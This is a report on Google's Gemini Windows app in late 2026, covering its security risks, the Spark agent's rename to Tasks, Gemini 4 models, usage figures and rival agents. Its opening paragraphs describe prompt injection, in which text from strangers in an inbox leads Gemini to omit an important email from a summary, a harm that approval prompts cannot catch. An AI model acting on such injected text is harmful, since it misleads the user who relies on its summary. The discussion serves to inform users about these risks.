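An approval prompt also can't help when the harm comes from something Gemini leaves out, because Gemini wouldn't ask the user to approve leaving an email out of a summary. In the competition's inbox scenario, the user gets a neat summary and misses her deadline. The only reliable protection is to check the inbox herself when it might contain something important, which makes the summary less useful.

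Users can lower the risk by disconnecting services they don't need. Someone who uses the Windows app only to polish drafts can leave Gmail disconnected without losing anything. Someone who wants help with email has a harder choice, because connecting Gmail also exposes the app to text written by strangers.

No flaw specific to the Windows app, such as one in its installer or sign-in handling, appears to have been published by early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring because the app is less than three months old. Most of the attacks described here target the Gemini service rather than the software on the PC, and a new one could affect Windows users even if the app itself had no flaw.

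## September to December 2026: updates, new models and use

The best-documented improvements for Windows users after the launch were made on Google's servers. In October Google renamed its Gemini Spark agent "Tasks", and in November made it free in six countries. Google also brought a new family of models, Gemini 4, to the Gemini app. There is much less evidence about changes to the Windows program itself.

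### The Windows program

At launch, Google promised to bring more features to Windows over time. In October it included the Windows app in its Gemini Drop, a monthly round-up of new features. 石井 (2026), in *新機能11個！2026年10月版「Gemini Drops」*, counted 11 items. The Windows entry may just have promoted the September release again, while the Mac app gained a link to Google's coding tool Antigravity.

Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects Google's announcements. Those from 24 November to 3 December covered new models, Google Meet, parental controls and tools for scientists, but no change to the Windows app. Google could have added features in the ten weeks before that, so the app may have more than it did at launch. Users can check by looking for screen sharing or connected folders in the current version.

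Windows users who want a Google agent to work on local files can also install Antigravity, a separate program. It is designed for programmers, so it would be an unusual choice for tasks such as sorting receipts.

### Spark becomes Tasks

*Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) dates the name change to October. The new name is easy to confuse with Google Tasks, Google's to-do list, which the agent can also edit.

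On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks was now free in six countries, though Google still required a Pro or Ultra subscription in some others. People start a task by moving a switch in the main chat from "Chat" to "Tasks". The switch should appear in the Windows app without an update because the app's window is mostly the Gemini website.

This cut the price of the agent for Americans with the Windows app from $19.99 a month to nothing. But the free plan has a quarter of Pro's usage allowance, so one demanding daily task could use up most of it.

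In the same announcement, Google added ways to use the agent outside the app and said it could make phone calls and pay for things. The table is based on *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

| Feature | Where | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the Gemini app | United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, India | Free |
| Phone calls to businesses | United States | Not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska |
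| Instructions by text message | United States | A US number with an eligible mobile carrier |
| Instructions by forwarded email | United States first | None stated |
| Card payments | United States first | Compatible Visa and Mastercard cards |

Email forwarding could be particularly useful on Windows, because someone who reads work-related bills in Outlook can send one to Gemini without connecting the whole mailbox. Forwarding still carries a risk of prompt injection. It also makes the desktop app slightly less necessary, since any email program can now start a task.

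Google uses digital tokens in place of card numbers for payments. Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026) reported that the agent is still designed to ask before buying anything and asks questions when an instruction is ambiguous. According to Rijo, Google acknowledged that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

Europa Press also reported that tasks run in a virtual machine dedicated to the user's account. This would explain how the agent can keep files between sessions.

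By late November, Gemini could connect to more than 50 outside services, including QuickBooks, Notion and Adobe Creative Cloud. These connections partly make up for the lack of folder access in the first Windows version, because Gemini can reach a file in Dropbox even if it can't open the same file on the PC.

Google also began replacing Gems, its older way of saving custom instructions, with the skills introduced with Spark. The change started in November for personal accounts and is due to reach businesses in March 2027 and schools in June. Google promised to convert existing Gems automatically.

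### Europe and work accounts

The day before the Windows launch, TNW (2026) reported that Google had given no reason for keeping Spark out of Europe. None of the six countries with free Tasks is in Europe. Europeans thinking of subscribing mainly for the agent may want to check Google's current list of countries first.

Google announced a separate agent for companies. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an always-on agent for work with its own Gmail account. A separate address could make it easier to tell the agent's messages from those of the employee it works for. Buying Gemini Agents doesn't necessarily give a company Tasks in the Windows app, so the new switch may not work with a company account.

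### Gemini 4 and the plans

Argon was the first Gemini 4 model in the app. Google announced it at the end of September and began releasing it to Pro and Ultra subscribers on 13 October, according to *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026). Three more models followed in the autumn.

Hydrogen is the fast model for everyday work, and it also runs the free version of Tasks. Carbon is the strongest at difficult reasoning and long jobs. Neon is in between, and users can adjust how long it thinks. Google made Hydrogen available to everyone in the Gemini app, Neon to Pro and Ultra subscribers, and Carbon only to Ultra subscribers, according to an announcement that Releasebot reproduced in early December. The announcement didn't list Argon, so the newer models may have replaced it in the app.

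Windows users almost certainly didn't need to update the app to get these models. The models run on Google's servers, and Google told subscribers just to choose Neon from the menu in the Gemini app. Screen sharing or access to local folders would be different, because the program on the PC has to do part of the work.

One of Google's tests gives some idea of what Ultra subscribers get for their money. Google had its models extract data from 1,036 scientific papers and compared the results with tables that experts made by hand. The F1 score combines the share of the data a model found with the share of its results that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Carbon scored 0.65 at about $1.05 per paper, and Neon scored 0.63 at about $0.38.

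Neon was nearly as good as Carbon at this kind of work, for little more than a third of the cost. Ultra costs at least five times as much as Pro, so if the result holds for ordinary office documents, Carbon alone would be a poor reason to upgrade. The result might not hold, and Carbon may be further ahead on harder problems. Both models scored low enough that anyone who asks Gemini to fill in a spreadsheet from PDFs should check the figures.

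A second test suggests that an assistant's tools can matter more than its model. Google asked three models to identify 100 chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. With internet access but no specialist tools, Argon and Carbon correctly identified between two-thirds and three-quarters of them, and the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash identified fewer than a quarter. With ready-made chemistry tools, all three correctly identified about 97%.

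Chemistry and tidying a Downloads folder are very different tasks, but the same principle probably applies to both. Moving from Hydrogen to Carbon wouldn't help a Windows user whose app can't open the folder.

On 2 December Google also released Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation that starts to answer in 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for its predecessor. Google announced it for all Gemini Live users in the Gemini app but didn't mention Windows. Gemini Live has mainly been a phone feature.

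Developers also got a preview of the model's ability to monitor a camera or screen and alert the user when something changes. An assistant could use this to warn a bookkeeper about a wrong total as she types it. To offer this on Windows, Google would first have to give the app access to the screen.

### How many people use Gemini

The Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users before the Windows version came out. Sundar Pichai reported 950 million on 22 July, and Google announced on 11 August that the app had passed one billion. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) noted that one billion was a minimum, because Google gave no exact figure.

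Pichai used the one billion figure again on 28 October, when Alphabet published its third-quarter results, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) put the increase over the year at 350 million. The Windows app can't have contributed to that growth up to August. The October figure doesn't show whether the app had an effect after that, because Gemini could have gained tens of millions of users since August and still have been described as having "one billion".

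These counts cover the whole Gemini app, so they don't show how many people use it on Windows. They are also monthly, so someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Daily use would be a better measure of a desktop assistant. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reported in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, which suggests that people were making a habit of it, but that figure also covers all devices.

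The same article reported more than one billion monthly users for AI Mode in Google Search, which Google counts separately from Gemini app users.

Outside companies such as Similarweb estimate how many visits websites get, partly by observing the browsing of a sample of people. This works reasonably well for a chatbot used in a browser tab, but it tends to miss questions typed into an installed program, because the person never visits the website in their browser.

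Gemini's share of web traffic would shrink if many people switched from the website to the Windows app, even if they used Gemini more. For example, a user who visited the website 20 times a week might install the app and ask 40 questions a week there instead. Her use would have gone up, but a web-traffic estimate could show it falling to zero.

### Getting onto Windows PCs

The same problem makes it hard to judge how much Microsoft gains from including Copilot with Windows. Similarweb estimated that Copilot received about 2% of web traffic to AI chatbots in the period to May 2026. That is a very small share for a product that hundreds of millions of PC owners already have, but it excludes much of the use that preinstallation would encourage, such as questions asked in the Copilot app.

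The figure does show that being on the PC hasn't made Copilot the most popular chatbot on the web. ChatGPT attracted a far larger web audience even though people had to find it themselves. Google can therefore hope to do well on Windows without Microsoft's help, especially since many PC owners already use Chrome and have a Google account.

Having to download the app is still an obstacle. Someone with a new PC has to want Gemini, find the right page and install the program, probably using Microsoft's Edge browser. In a 2024 study published by Mozilla, Harry Brignull and Cennydd Bowles found that Microsoft used misleading designs to steer Windows users towards Edge. Mozilla had an interest in the subject because it makes a rival browser, Firefox. The study wasn't about AI assistants, but it is a reason to think that Microsoft would use its control of Windows to promote Copilot too.

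Google could try to get around this by paying PC makers to preinstall Gemini, but a US court has limited such deals. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. In December 2025 he also set a one-year limit on contracts that make Google's search or AI app the default.

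Under those rules, Google can pay a manufacturer to include Gemini but not to leave out ChatGPT or Claude. A new PC could come with several assistants that might all use the Alt+Space shortcut.

### What rivals did after September

OpenAI and Anthropic released new agents in the weeks after the Windows launch. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, together with ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace. Anthropic followed on 22 October with Claude Duet, aimed at companies and professionals. By mid-November Meta's assistant, Muse, could make phone calls for its users. Europa Press presented Tasks as an alternative to all three.

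These are general agents, not Windows features, so they don't change the comparison of desktop tools much. They do show how quickly an advantage can disappear, since Google added phone calls to its agent within days of the news about Muse.

Google's clearest advantage has been its connection to Gmail and Drive. On 24 November it made its Workspace MCP servers generally available, according to the announcement that Releasebot reproduced, which made that advantage easier for other companies to match. The servers use the same standard as Spark's custom connections and let an outside agent work in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar and other Workspace services. An employee could then ask a rival's agent to compare a contract in Drive with a spreadsheet on a Windows PC, if the employer allowed it.

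From 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents to use MCP to access Workspace data. From April, it will charge developers who choose the higher usage tier and exceed the free allowance. Google also limits how long developers can store certain data. Employers can require outside agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as sharing a file.
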